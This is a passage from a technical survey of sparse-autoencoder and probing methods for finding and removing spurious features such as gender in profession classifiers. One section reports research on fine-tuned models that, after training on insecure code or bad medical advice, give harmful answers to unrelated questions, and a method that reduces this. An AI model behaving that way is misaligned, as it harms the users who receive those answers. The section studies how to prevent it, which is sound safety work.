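Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder was the main problem by keeping the dictionaries of trained SAEs and computing new codes with FISTA, starting either from an empty code or from the encoder's output. Neither version recovered the factors much better than the original encoder. The learned directions were substantially wrong, and even a perfect search for codes can't compensate for that, whether or not the dictionary satisfies restricted isometry.

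They conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. This fits the earlier evidence that correlated features merge, and that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while containing few of the true atoms. But replacing the encoder after training doesn't rule it out as a cause. An SAE learns its directions from the codes its encoder produces, so a limited encoder can lead to a bad dictionary. FISTA's success on smaller problems suggests that this happens, since it learned good directions from the same kind of data. At 5,000 factors, though, its directions were also poor, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25 to the true ones, so better inference during training is evidently not enough at that scale.

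Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied their method to language models, using eight standard text classification tasks, three of them based on *Bias in Bios*. For Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.79% with their method, 94.63% with a TopK autoencoder and 95.62% with raw activations. For Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.38%, 92.21% and 92.21%.

These tests include no distribution shift, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural texts. They show that per-input sparse coding is feasible with 16,384 latents and performs no worse on ordinary data. Its advantage of 0.17 percentage points over raw activations is not evidence that the advantage would remain when a correlation breaks. The method still worked with 500 factors, but a language model may well represent more than that.

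### Whitening instead of sparsity

*Whitening* is a much simpler remedy that needs no dictionary. It centres the activations and rescales them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) argue that this removes ordinary probes' bias towards high-variance features.

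The preference comes from the L2 penalty. If the training classes are separable and the penalty is very small, the probe approaches the smallest weight vector that separates them by a fixed margin. Let λₖ be the variance of the activations along the k-th principal component, and vₖ the probe's weight on that component after rescaling it to variance 1. The squared length of the original weight vector is then

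Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

Using a component with 25 times the variance therefore costs only 1/25 as much. After whitening, every component costs the same.

Holstege and colleagues use artificial data with a core feature, a spurious feature five times as large, and many noise coordinates. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. An ordinary probe relied heavily on the spurious feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions, so it did badly when that feature agreed with the label only half the time. For the whitened probe, their formula shows that the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the score and the spurious feature about 0.02.

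Whitening succeeds here because the core feature is the better predictor once scale no longer matters. As the spurious feature's agreement with the label approaches 100%, the same formula gives both features a contribution of about 0.5. Whitening therefore couldn't identify profession as the right feature in data where every professor is male and every nurse is female.

On real data, Holstege and colleagues measured accuracy in the group where each probe did worst. Whitening raised this worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, where the task is to identify the type of bird in a picture whose background usually matches the type. It also brought a significant gain on CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. The change was not significant on MultiNLI, where the task is to identify logical relations between sentences and the spurious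 feature is negation words.

The method assumes that spurious features have high variance, which Holstege and colleagues suggest may not be true of negation words. Sparse dictionaries prioritise strong features. Choosing latents by the difference in their average activations also favours them, since a latent with larger activations gets a larger difference. If spurious features usually have high variance, an SAE would tend to keep them first and a sparse probe would tend to select them.

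When there are few training examples, whitening can inflate directions that contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues reduced this effect by adjusting the estimated variances. They also combined whitening with three existing methods for making probes more robust. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the two methods that use labels for the spurious feature. With the third, which needs no such labels, it lowered that accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 percentage points.

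## Separating and removing spurious features

Sparse probes alone were not robust when spurious correlations broke, but a dictionary can be useful without favouring the causal feature. If it represents the spurious feature in separate latents, a person can delete them. Marks and colleagues tested this on their classifiers trained on male professors and female nurses, using a method they named SHIFT.

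### Finding the latents behind a classifier

SHIFT starts from a *sparse feature circuit*, which is the set of latents with the largest effects on some measure of the output and the connections between them. The latents can come from any layer, because Marks and colleagues use a separate dictionary for each part of the network. For example, in a circuit for choosing between "has" and "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees", some latents detect whether the subject is singular, and others carry that information past the end of the clause.

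For the profession classifiers, the measure m was the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the training label. Ablating every latent separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues used the gradient to estimate the effect of setting a latent's activation a to zero:

IE ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a.

If a latent has activation 3, and raising it by 1 would lower m by 0.2, then removing it should raise m by about 0.6. One backward pass gives the gradients for all latents. This estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they used a slower version that averages the gradient over ten points between a and zero. They then added up each latent's effects over the words of each biography, averaged the totals across biographies, and kept the latents above a threshold. This left 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B.

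The circuit also includes the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, since the network uses what the dictionaries fail to capture. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. In the grammar experiments, removing the error terms of its dictionaries severely hurt the model's performance.

### Deleting gender from the profession classifier

In the second step of SHIFT, a person looks at the texts that activate each latent in the circuit and the words the latent promotes, then decides whether it is relevant to the profession. The third step sets the irrelevant latents to zero. An optional fourth step retrains the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, using activations from the edited network. None of the steps uses labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors, which appear only in the test data.

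The table gives percentages on that balanced test data. A perfect profession classifier would match the person's gender 50% of the time, so a gender figure near 50 is best.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
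| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

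With retraining, SHIFT came close to the oracle on every measure, although the oracle had the labels that SHIFT is designed to work without. Retraining made the largest difference for Gemma. The deletions had probably shifted the classifier's scores, so the old boundary between the professions was in the wrong place. Retraining on biased data did not bring the bias back. With most of the gender signal gone, profession had apparently become the easier way to fit the labels.

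Removing neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose them. They explain that the neurons with the most influence on gender are also useful for profession. But their "neurons" were coordinates of the activations at various points in the network, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from hidden units are much smaller. Removing hidden units instead might therefore narrow the gap.

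The concept bottleneck is a stronger competitor to SHIFT. Its classifier receives only a measure of how closely an activation matches each concept vector in a list. For Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT without retraining and somewhat worse than SHIFT with retraining. So a list of concepts can provide much of the benefit without a sparse dictionary.

### The same latents for the opposite task

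A gender classifier trained on the same biographies would have the same dictionary and circuit, but the person inspecting the latents would delete the nursing ones and keep the gender ones. The causal knowledge in SHIFT therefore comes from a person who knows what the classifier is for.

Marks and colleagues similarly argue that an unintended signal is a problem because it is unintended, even if it predicts the labels well. They also acknowledge that people may judge the same latent differently. Their test involved two professions and a shortcut that almost anybody would recognise, so it doesn't show how well people would do with a less familiar shortcut.

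### Dictionaries trained for one subject

SHIFT can delete only features the dictionary has captured. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to capture more by training *specialised* autoencoders. They used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, then fine-tuned general dictionaries for Pythia-70M on that text. They ranked latents by their effect on gender predictions, using the balanced labels instead of human judgement, and chose how many to delete based on the resulting profession accuracy on separate data.

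Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with the specialised dictionaries and 76.0% with the general ones, which is the 12.5-point gain the paper's abstract reports. After retraining, the gap was only half a point (89.5% and 89.0%). The figures for the general dictionaries are identical to those Marks and colleagues reported for latents chosen by people. If Muhamed and colleagues reused those results, the 12.5-point gain includes the effect of using labels to choose latents.

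Their second experiment is more informative about missing latents. They cut the general dictionaries from 32,768 latents to 4,096 and repeated the deletion. Worst-group accuracy was 48.6%, and retraining raised it only to 57.1%. The classifier's predictions still matched gender in 68.8% of cases, presumably because much of the gender signal was now in the reconstruction error, which deleting latents does not remove. Training the small dictionaries further on the retrieved text raised worst-group accuracy to 78.8%, or 88.5% with retraining. Dictionary size therefore matters less if the training text covers the right subject.

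### Scoring separation automatically

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes two scores based on the work of Marks and colleagues. These scores use labels instead of a human judge, so researchers can compare many dictionaries.

The first is *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR). It needs a target attribute, such as profession, and a spurious one, such as gender. The test trains a probe on data where the two always agree, finds the N latents whose average activation differs most between the two values of the spurious attribute, and sets them to zero. The score is

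SCR = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base),

where A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data, A_ablated its accuracy after the deletion, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the deletion closed the whole gap.

Applying the formula to SHIFT without retraining gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia, but only 0.30 for Gemma. With retraining, the Gemma classifier would score 1. SCR doesn't retrain the probe, so a deletion that removes the bias can still score low if it leaves the probe's boundary in the wrong place.

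*Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) tests whether a dictionary separates related classes, such as four professions. The test trains one probe per profession and deletes the N latents that most affect one probe, such as the one for nurses. If that probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the other three lose 5 on average, the score for nurses is 0.15. The test repeats this for the other professions and averages the results. TPP involves no spurious correlation, but a dictionary that can't separate nurses from surgeons probably can't separate either profession from gender.

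### Scores across designs and sparsity levels

SCR scores are fairly low in practice. In the results published with *SAEBench*, a ready-made dictionary with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B scores 0.284 at N = 10 and 0.344 at N = 500. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.287 for the same dictionary at N = 10 but only 0.174 for one with about 65,000 latents. At N = 100, the larger dictionary scored slightly higher, 0.364 against 0.347. A plausible reason for the gap at N = 10 is that the larger dictionary splits gender over more latents, so deleting ten of them removes less of it.

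Improving a dictionary in other ways can lower its SCR. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that, in ReLU-based autoencoders, clearly improved how well a few latents detect concepts and how well they edit one fact without changing others, but notably lowered SCR.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) forced the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. With 65,000 latents, this raised SCR at every sparsity level tested for Pythia-160M. For Gemma-2-2B, standard training was marginally better up to an L0 of about 110, above which aligned training was better by a growing margin. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective about which latents it activates. The Gemma-2-2B result suggests the opposite, because a higher L0 means that more latents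 are active and the autoencoder is less selective.

### What the scores can tell apart

Chanin tested whether such comparisons are reliable by scoring the same dictionaries five times with different random seeds. For the Gemma dictionary with 65,000 latents, he calculated that two single-run SCR scores must differ by more than 0.031 at N = 10, or 0.086 at N = 500, for the difference to be meaningful. For TPP at N = 50, the threshold was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

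Chanin then found that SCR and TPP scores at N = 500 both got worse as dictionaries trained longer. Even at N = 10, the usual setting, SCR fell during training for two of the four dictionaries. He also trained four similar designs from three seeds each, and a different design scored highest on SCR at N = 10 for each seed.

The most serious problem appeared in artificial data with 16,384 known atoms. Chanin compared 35 trained dictionaries with an ideal one that contained the 4,096 most common atoms and their exact activations. At N = 10, eleven of the trained dictionaries had a higher SCR than the ideal one. Among the trained dictionaries, the rank correlation between SCR and similarity to the true atoms was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500. At N = 500, then, dictionaries closer to the true atoms tended to score worse.

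The fixed number of deletions may explain part of this. In an ideal dictionary, a single latent can carry the whole spurious feature, so the other nine or 499 deletions remove other features. If a dictionary spreads the spurious feature over hundreds of latents, deleting more of them removes more of it.

SCR can distinguish a working dictionary from a broken one. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained dictionary, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. The accuracy of probes on a few latents and the score for readable descriptions hardly changed, because neither uses the decoder. Chanin nevertheless advises against using SCR or TPP to evaluate autoencoders. A few runs can't establish the marginal advantage of standard training at low L0, or the better scores that Chanin and colleagues could not explain in some Matryoshka autoencoders.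 At present, SCR and TPP provide little evidence on whether a stricter sparsity limit makes spurious features easier to remove.

### Muting a labelled shortcut in images

Accuracy in the worst group is a more direct measure, and *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test deletion in image classifiers on two datasets. The first, ISIC, contains images of skin tumours. Half of the benign tumours have a coloured bandage next to them, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do, so a classifier can learn that a bandage means a benign tumour. In the other, Waterbirds, 95% of the training pictures show the bird on its usual background.

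Ahsan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the final classification. They used a small set of labelled images to measure how strongly each latent correlates with the shortcut, then set the top 1% of latents to zero and left the classifier unchanged. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), one of the methods they compared, retrains the final layer instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images for each of the four groups.

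| Dataset and network | Original | Muting, 25 labels | DFR, 25 labels | Muting, 200 labels | DFR, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

Muting improved on the original network in all four cases. It works especially well with few labels, probably because ranking latents by correlation needs less data than fitting a new final layer. With AlexNet, the older of the two networks, muting did worse than DFR in three of the four comparisons. Ahsan and colleagues did not report results for muting the network's own units in the same way, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the dictionary.

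The causal knowledge here comes from the labels. The labelled sets contain equal numbers of each combination of class and shortcut, so a latent for water can't rank high just because water birds usually appear on water. Muting also worked when the labelled images came from a single class, for example benign tumours with and without bandages. Within one class, a latent can't correlate with the bandage just because it detects benign tumours. On ISIC with ResNet50 and 25 labels per group, worst-group accuracy was still 74.3% in this single-class setting.

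### Finding the shortcut in weight changes

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) try to remove spurious correlations without labels or a dictionary. They study shortcuts that a language model learns during fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. For example, a model trained to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They attribute this to a malicious persona that all the training examples share.

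Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and examines the change ΔW in each weight matrix. Every example pushes the weights towards the persona in the same direction, while the examples of insecure code differ from one another. The shared part should therefore dominate ΔW, and GRASP takes the largest component of ΔW, a matrix of the form uvᵀ, as the shortcut. It then starts again from the original model and subtracts this component from every gradient g:

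g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

A theorem gives a lower bound on how well the component found this way matches the true shortcut. Apart from a term that shrinks with more data, the bound is 1 − 2t/(s√r), where s is the average strength of the shortcut in the gradients, t is the strength of the consistent part of the task, and r is the number of roughly equal directions over which that part is spread. If s is five times t, the bound without the extra term is 0.90 for r = 16 and 0.60 for r = 1.

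When a coding model with 32 billion parameters was fine-tuned in the ordinary way to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers in 4.0% of its coherent responses to general questions. GRASP reduced this to zero, and the model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. With an earlier method that deletes labelled dictionary latents during fine-tuning, 2.4% of answers were harmful and the model wrote insecure code in 87.3% of cases. GRASP needed three passes through the data for its best result; after two, the model wrote insecure code in 86.2% of cases.

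Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also argue that the goal should be to remove the correlation, not the feature, since the model may need the feature for legitimate purposes. GRASP leaves the original weights along uvᵀ unchanged and only prevents new reliance on them. Their experiment with a smaller model trained on bad medical advice supports this. Deleting the shortcut's direction from the activations reduced harmful answers to 0.3%, but the score for following the training task fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. With GRASP, harmful answers fell to 0.5% and the task score didn't change.

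GRASP needs no labels to find the component, but it assumes that the shortcut is the strong, uniform part of the training signal and the task is the varied part. This may not hold for the biographies, where telling nurses from professors could be as uniform as telling women from men. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the component and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it, so the method again relies on human judgement.

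### Unnamed, spread out or merged

SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but someone has to recognise it when they see it. Suppose a latent responds to the name of a particular hospital. The name could be reasonable evidence that a person is a nurse, or it could predict nursing only because most of the nurses' biographies came from that hospital's website. The latent would have the same description in both cases, so only someone who knew how the data had been collected could tell which was true. SCR and the muting method avoid this judgement, but they first need someone to name the shortcut and label examples of it.

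A shortcut spread over many latents is harder to remove completely. If 20 latents contribute equally to the gender signal and a researcher deletes ten, the remaining signal is half as strong but still separates the training classes perfectly, so a retrained classifier could recover the old bias by doubling its weights. With an L2 penalty, doubling the weights quadruples the penalty, and the classifier may then rely more on profession. An incomplete deletion can therefore be enough if the valid feature is strong, but otherwise retraining may bring the shortcut back.

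Merging is worse, because keeping a "female nurse" latent preserves the bias, while deleting it also removes evidence about the profession. That loss can be large. When Marks and colleagues deleted neurons from Gemma, accuracy in the worst group fell from 18.2% to 5.6%. A person can recognise a merged latent from its description but can't fix the problem by choosing which latents to delete.

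## Adding causal information to dictionary learning

SHIFT and the muting method add causal knowledge only after training, when a latent may already mix gender with profession. Other methods add information during training, before such a latent can form. Some use data in which one correlated feature appears without the other, which could help isolate spurious features. Others use the network's output to find mediating features.

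### Pairs of texts

An ordinary SAE encodes one activation at a time. The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues encodes the difference between the activations of two texts. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three, and the method does not need labels identifying those three.

If activations are a linear function of the concepts, whatever the two texts share cancels out in the difference δ. Training minimises the average of

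‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², subject to an average ‖r(δ)‖₁ of at most β,

where r is the encoder and q the decoder. Both are linear apart from a constant, so an entry of the code can be negative, for example when the second text is less formal than the first. The theorem limits the number of non-zero entries, and training replaces this count with the L1 total.

Without the limit, the best solutions recover the concept changes only up to an invertible linear mixture. They recover each change separately, up to order and scale, when the limit is set to the true average number of changes. The method therefore needs sparsity in the concepts that change between texts, as in the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, rather than in the concepts active in each text.

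The main condition is that for any two concepts, some pairs of texts differ in the first but not the second, and others differ in the second but not the first. The concepts may be correlated, and a pair may differ in all of them but one. But if the biographies are all of female nurses and male professors, any two differ in both gender and profession or in neither, so pairing them does not help separate the two concepts. The data still have to include some male nurses or female professors.

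The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. If gender and profession instead always change by fixed amounts, we can compare the true directions with a dictionary that replaces "nursing" with a merged "female nurse" direction.

| The two texts differ in | Entries needed with "female" and "nursing" | Entries needed with "female" and "female nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 1 | 1 |
| Profession only | 1 | 2 |
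| Both (a female nurse and a male professor) | 2 | 1 |

The merged dictionary is sparser if pairs of the last kind outnumber pairs that differ only in profession. If the two amounts vary independently, pairs of the last kind need two entries in either dictionary, and the dictionary of true directions is sparser.

The guarantee also requires the directions of all the concepts that ever change to be linearly independent. There can't be more of these concepts than the activation has dimensions, so the guarantee doesn't cover superposition among them. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers can form pairs by drawing any two texts from a dataset, but random pairs from a broad corpus would probably together differ in more concepts than the activation has dimensions.

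### How well the pairs worked

Joshi and colleagues measured how strongly each concept's label correlates with the matching latent, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows averages for Gemma-2-2B.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Ready-made SAE | Linear probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in English or French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
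| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Prompts that a model refuses or answers | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is largest for correlated concepts. But each pair in that dataset changes at most one of the two concepts, so every difference points along a single concept's direction, which is nearly as informative as a label. On the biographies, the score varied by ±0.21, so the lead over ordinary SAEs is not reliable.

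They also tested whether a direction learned on one subject works on another. They learned the change from English to French from words for occupations, then applied it to words for household objects. The sparse shift autoencoder's direction transferred well, while those from SAEs did no better than simple baselines. Another test used gender directions to steer Gemma on prompts about typically male jobs, such as the CEO of a technology start-up. The sparse shift autoencoder's direction made Gemma write female pronouns at a lower steering strength than the ready-made SAE's did.

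These results are encouraging, but they don't closely link accurate steering to the theorem. When Joshi and colleagues used more latents than there were changing concepts, steering became more accurate even though the latents matched the true concepts much less closely.

The method is meant to separate features that can change independently of each other. It does not directly target invariance or mediation, and someone still has to decide which of the separated features a classifier should use.

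### Masking words at random

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) break up correlations by replacing tokens in the language model's input with "...", each with probability 0.3. They then train the dictionary on the resulting activations with the usual loss. This method is not guaranteed to recover the true features.

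Masking could help a dictionary separate two words that always occur together, once each per text, because it removes the second word from 30% of the texts that keep the first. But if a biography reveals the person's gender in five places, masking hides all five in only 0.24% of cases. The method therefore seems better suited to brief cues than to features spread throughout a text.

It is also unclear why masking should reduce absorption in the standard example, where a latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short". The starting letter and the identity of the word are both features of "short", so masking removes both or neither. Narayanaswamy and colleagues nevertheless found less absorption at an L0 of 20, using Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, the score rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma-2-2B.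 At an L0 of 80, the score for Gemma fell from 99.0 to 97.3.

The results for removing spurious features, measured by SCR in percent, were mixed.

| Model and training | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ordinary | 19.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Pythia, masked | 20.3 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 22.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma, masked | 21.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 32.8 |

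Masking raised the score in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three. Four of the gains exceed Chanin's threshold for a meaningful difference when the test deletes ten latents (about 3 points), and one of those also exceeds the threshold for 500 latents (nearly 9 points). None of the three decreases is large enough to pass either threshold. Masking therefore probably helps in some settings, though the thresholds come from a different dictionary.

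Narayanaswamy and colleagues also used the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. At an L0 of 20, masking improved the average performance of probes on the latents by 1.5% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma, but probes on raw activations still performed better.

This method targets spurious correlations more directly than the others with results on shifted data, but it can't distinguish them from valid ones. It weakens the link between "nurse" and "patient" as readily as the link between "nurse" and "she". Masking leaves the sparsity penalty unchanged and only changes the co-occurrences that the penalty can use.

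### Shared concepts and the order of words

Researchers may also know which texts share a concept. According to Joshi and colleagues, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved that sets of texts selected by concept identify the linear subspaces that represent the concepts, up to a linear transformation. This locates the part of the activation that holds the concepts but doesn't determine the individual directions within it. Sparse shift autoencoders recover something similar without their sparsity limit.

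The order of words provides information without any labels. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model how concepts at one token depend on earlier ones:

z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_{t−τ} + M z_t + ε_t.

The matrices B_τ describe the influence of concepts τ tokens earlier, M describes relations between concepts at the same token, and ε_t is whatever these can't predict. The activation is a linear function of z_t, and the loss is the reconstruction error plus

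α‖ε_t‖₁ + β(Σ_τ ‖B_τ‖₁ + ‖M‖₁).

The loss favours codes in which few values are unexpected and few concepts influence one another, but it does not penalise the code itself. The L1 term on ε_t corresponds to a sharply peaked noise distribution, which avoids the rotation problem that Gaussian noise would cause.

The model identifies the concepts up to order and scale if earlier concepts affect later ones in varied enough ways and the network of influences is sparse. The influences are identifiable too if the concepts at a token that directly influence one another have different sets of earlier causes. The theorem also requires a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere. A concept that is exactly zero in most texts has no such density, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of code that an SAE is meant to find.

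On artificial data with 128 to 1,024 concepts, the correlation between learned and true concepts was about 0.9. An earlier method with similar guarantees ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. In activations from Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that a latent for "appeals" in legal texts predicted a later one for "affirmed". They measured how many standard deviations the coefficient of such a relation stood out from the others. For legal texts, the score was 19.95 with their method and 0.54 with a regression on the codes of an ordinary SAE.

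On standard tests of individual latents, the method performed about as well as ordinary SAEs. For example, it scored 0.67 at detecting concepts from a few latents, compared with 0.66 for a ReLU autoencoder and 0.71 for a TopK one.

The relations it finds are not necessarily invariant. If most nurses in a corpus are women, the model could learn that "she" predicts nursing vocabulary a few words later, and the coefficient for that relation would change if hiring changed. A relation between concepts in successive activations also does not establish that either concept affects the network's output.

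### Preserving the network's output

The usual reconstruction error weights every direction in the activation equally, even if later layers ignore some of them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced it with the change in the network's output. They inserted the dictionary's reconstruction into the network, ran the remaining layers and used the KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the original ones. The loss is this divergence plus the L1 penalty on the code.

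For a small reconstruction error e, the KL divergence is about ½eᵀFe, where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature has strength 1 and sensitivity 0.01, and another has strength 0.2 and sensitivity 1. Leaving out the first gives a squared error of 1 and leaving out the second only 0.04, so an ordinary dictionary would keep the first over the second. But the KL divergence is about 0.005 without the first and 0.02 without the second, so minimising it would favour the second.

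The table compares three dictionaries for GPT-2 small that preserve its predictions about equally well. The third, the downstream version, also has to reproduce the activations in later layers.

| Training objective | Active latents per token (L0) | Latents in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
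| Preserve the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Much of what an ordinary dictionary encodes is therefore unnecessary for predicting the next token. Sparsity still limits how many output-relevant directions the dictionary can use at once. Adding causal information is a clear improvement if the aim is to describe mediating features concisely.

The output alone may not determine which features those are. The profession classifier's score is w·x plus a constant, so a dictionary with one latent along w and another along −w can reproduce it exactly with at most one latent active. Training a dictionary to preserve the classifier's output would favour this solution, but its latents combine gender and profession just as the classifier does, so they would be useless for removing the bias.

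A language model predicts thousands of tokens, which constrains the dictionary much more, but the problem remains. Braun and colleagues found that dictionaries trained only to preserve the output learned quite different features from different random seeds. Their reconstructions also greatly changed the activations in later layers, so the network could be computing the same output in a different way. The downstream version largely avoided both problems. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary dictionary.

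*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* reduces the compute needed by adding the KL term only for the last 25 million of 500 million training tokens. This is the fine-tuning that lowered SCR in ReLU-based dictionaries, so training a dictionary to preserve the model's output doesn't necessarily make spurious features easier to remove.

### Selecting latents by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction error and changed the choice of active latents. They rank latents not by the activation zᵢ alone, as TopK does, but by

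zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·∇L|),

where dᵢ is the latent's direction and ∇L is the gradient of the language model's prediction loss. The product zᵢ|dᵢ·∇L| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were zero. With β = 10, a latent with activation 2 and no effect on the loss gets a score of 2, while one with activation 1 and a slope of 0.3 gets a score of 4.

In GPT-2 small, equally large changes to an activation differed in effect by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on their direction, so activation size alone is a poor guide to importance. On average, steering with the gradient-selected latents raised the probability of the tokens they pointed towards by over five times as much as steering with TopK latents. The strongest latents of each kind were about equally effective, but the gradient-selected latents had a higher average because fewer of them had little effect.

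Olmo and colleagues also report that end-to-end latents seem to have less influence than standard ones. Evidently, a group of latents can preserve the output even if some of them don't control it well individually.

A drawback of using the gradient is that the prediction loss depends on the token that actually comes next, so the same activation can get different codes depending on what follows it. The method keeps the same sparsity limit but selects latents partly by their estimated effect. Like end-to-end training, it targets mediation, and it would favour a gender latent whenever gender affects the prediction.

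### Blending the codes of two tokens

A third way to favour mediating features is to intervene on the codes during training. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tried this after finding interpretable latents that had no effect on the model's output. They trained small language models on artificial languages with known grammars, including arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands. One latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. Setting it to zero or to either extreme did not change what the model generated, and the model still added four expressions to a sequence that needed four.

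In a simple version of English, changing a latent for adjectives had no visible effect either. This may be because the models stored the same information in other latents too, so changing one was not enough.

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the training loss. Let l₁ and l₂ be the codes of two tokens from the same sequence, and let g be the rest of the computation, from the decoder to the output. For a random λ between 0 and 1, the term is

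‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − [λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)]‖².

The method requires a blend of two tokens' codes to produce the same blend of their outputs. It pairs each token with the one in its sequence that has the most similar code, so that the intervention is small. It therefore uses natural variation between tokens instead of labelled interventions.

With this term, latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had the expected effects. For example, raising the adjective latent made nouns more likely to come next, but the text became much less grammatical once the effect was large.

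But the term doesn't directly reward a causal effect. It is zero if g is linear, whatever the latents represent, and also if a change doesn't affect the output. Menon and colleagues recognise that it favours features with a roughly linear effect. In their English grammar, an adjective always has a noun after it, but what follows a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The model needs its highly nonlinear attention layers to tell these cases apart. The method found no causal latents for nouns or for the arithmetic or bracket languages, where the model has to keep count.

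The method targets mediation and has been tried only on two-layer models. It keeps the usual sparsity constraint, which is still needed because the new term alone does not favour separating one feature from another.

### Concepts that separate behaviours

Goyal and colleagues start from a behaviour and look for the few concepts that explain it, without describing the rest of the activation. Their example is a model that predicts from a biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. Its answer is usually yes for doctors and lawyers and no for painters and teachers. For accountants and lecturers, its answer depends on the person's gender. Two concepts, occupation and gender, can explain these four classes of behaviour.

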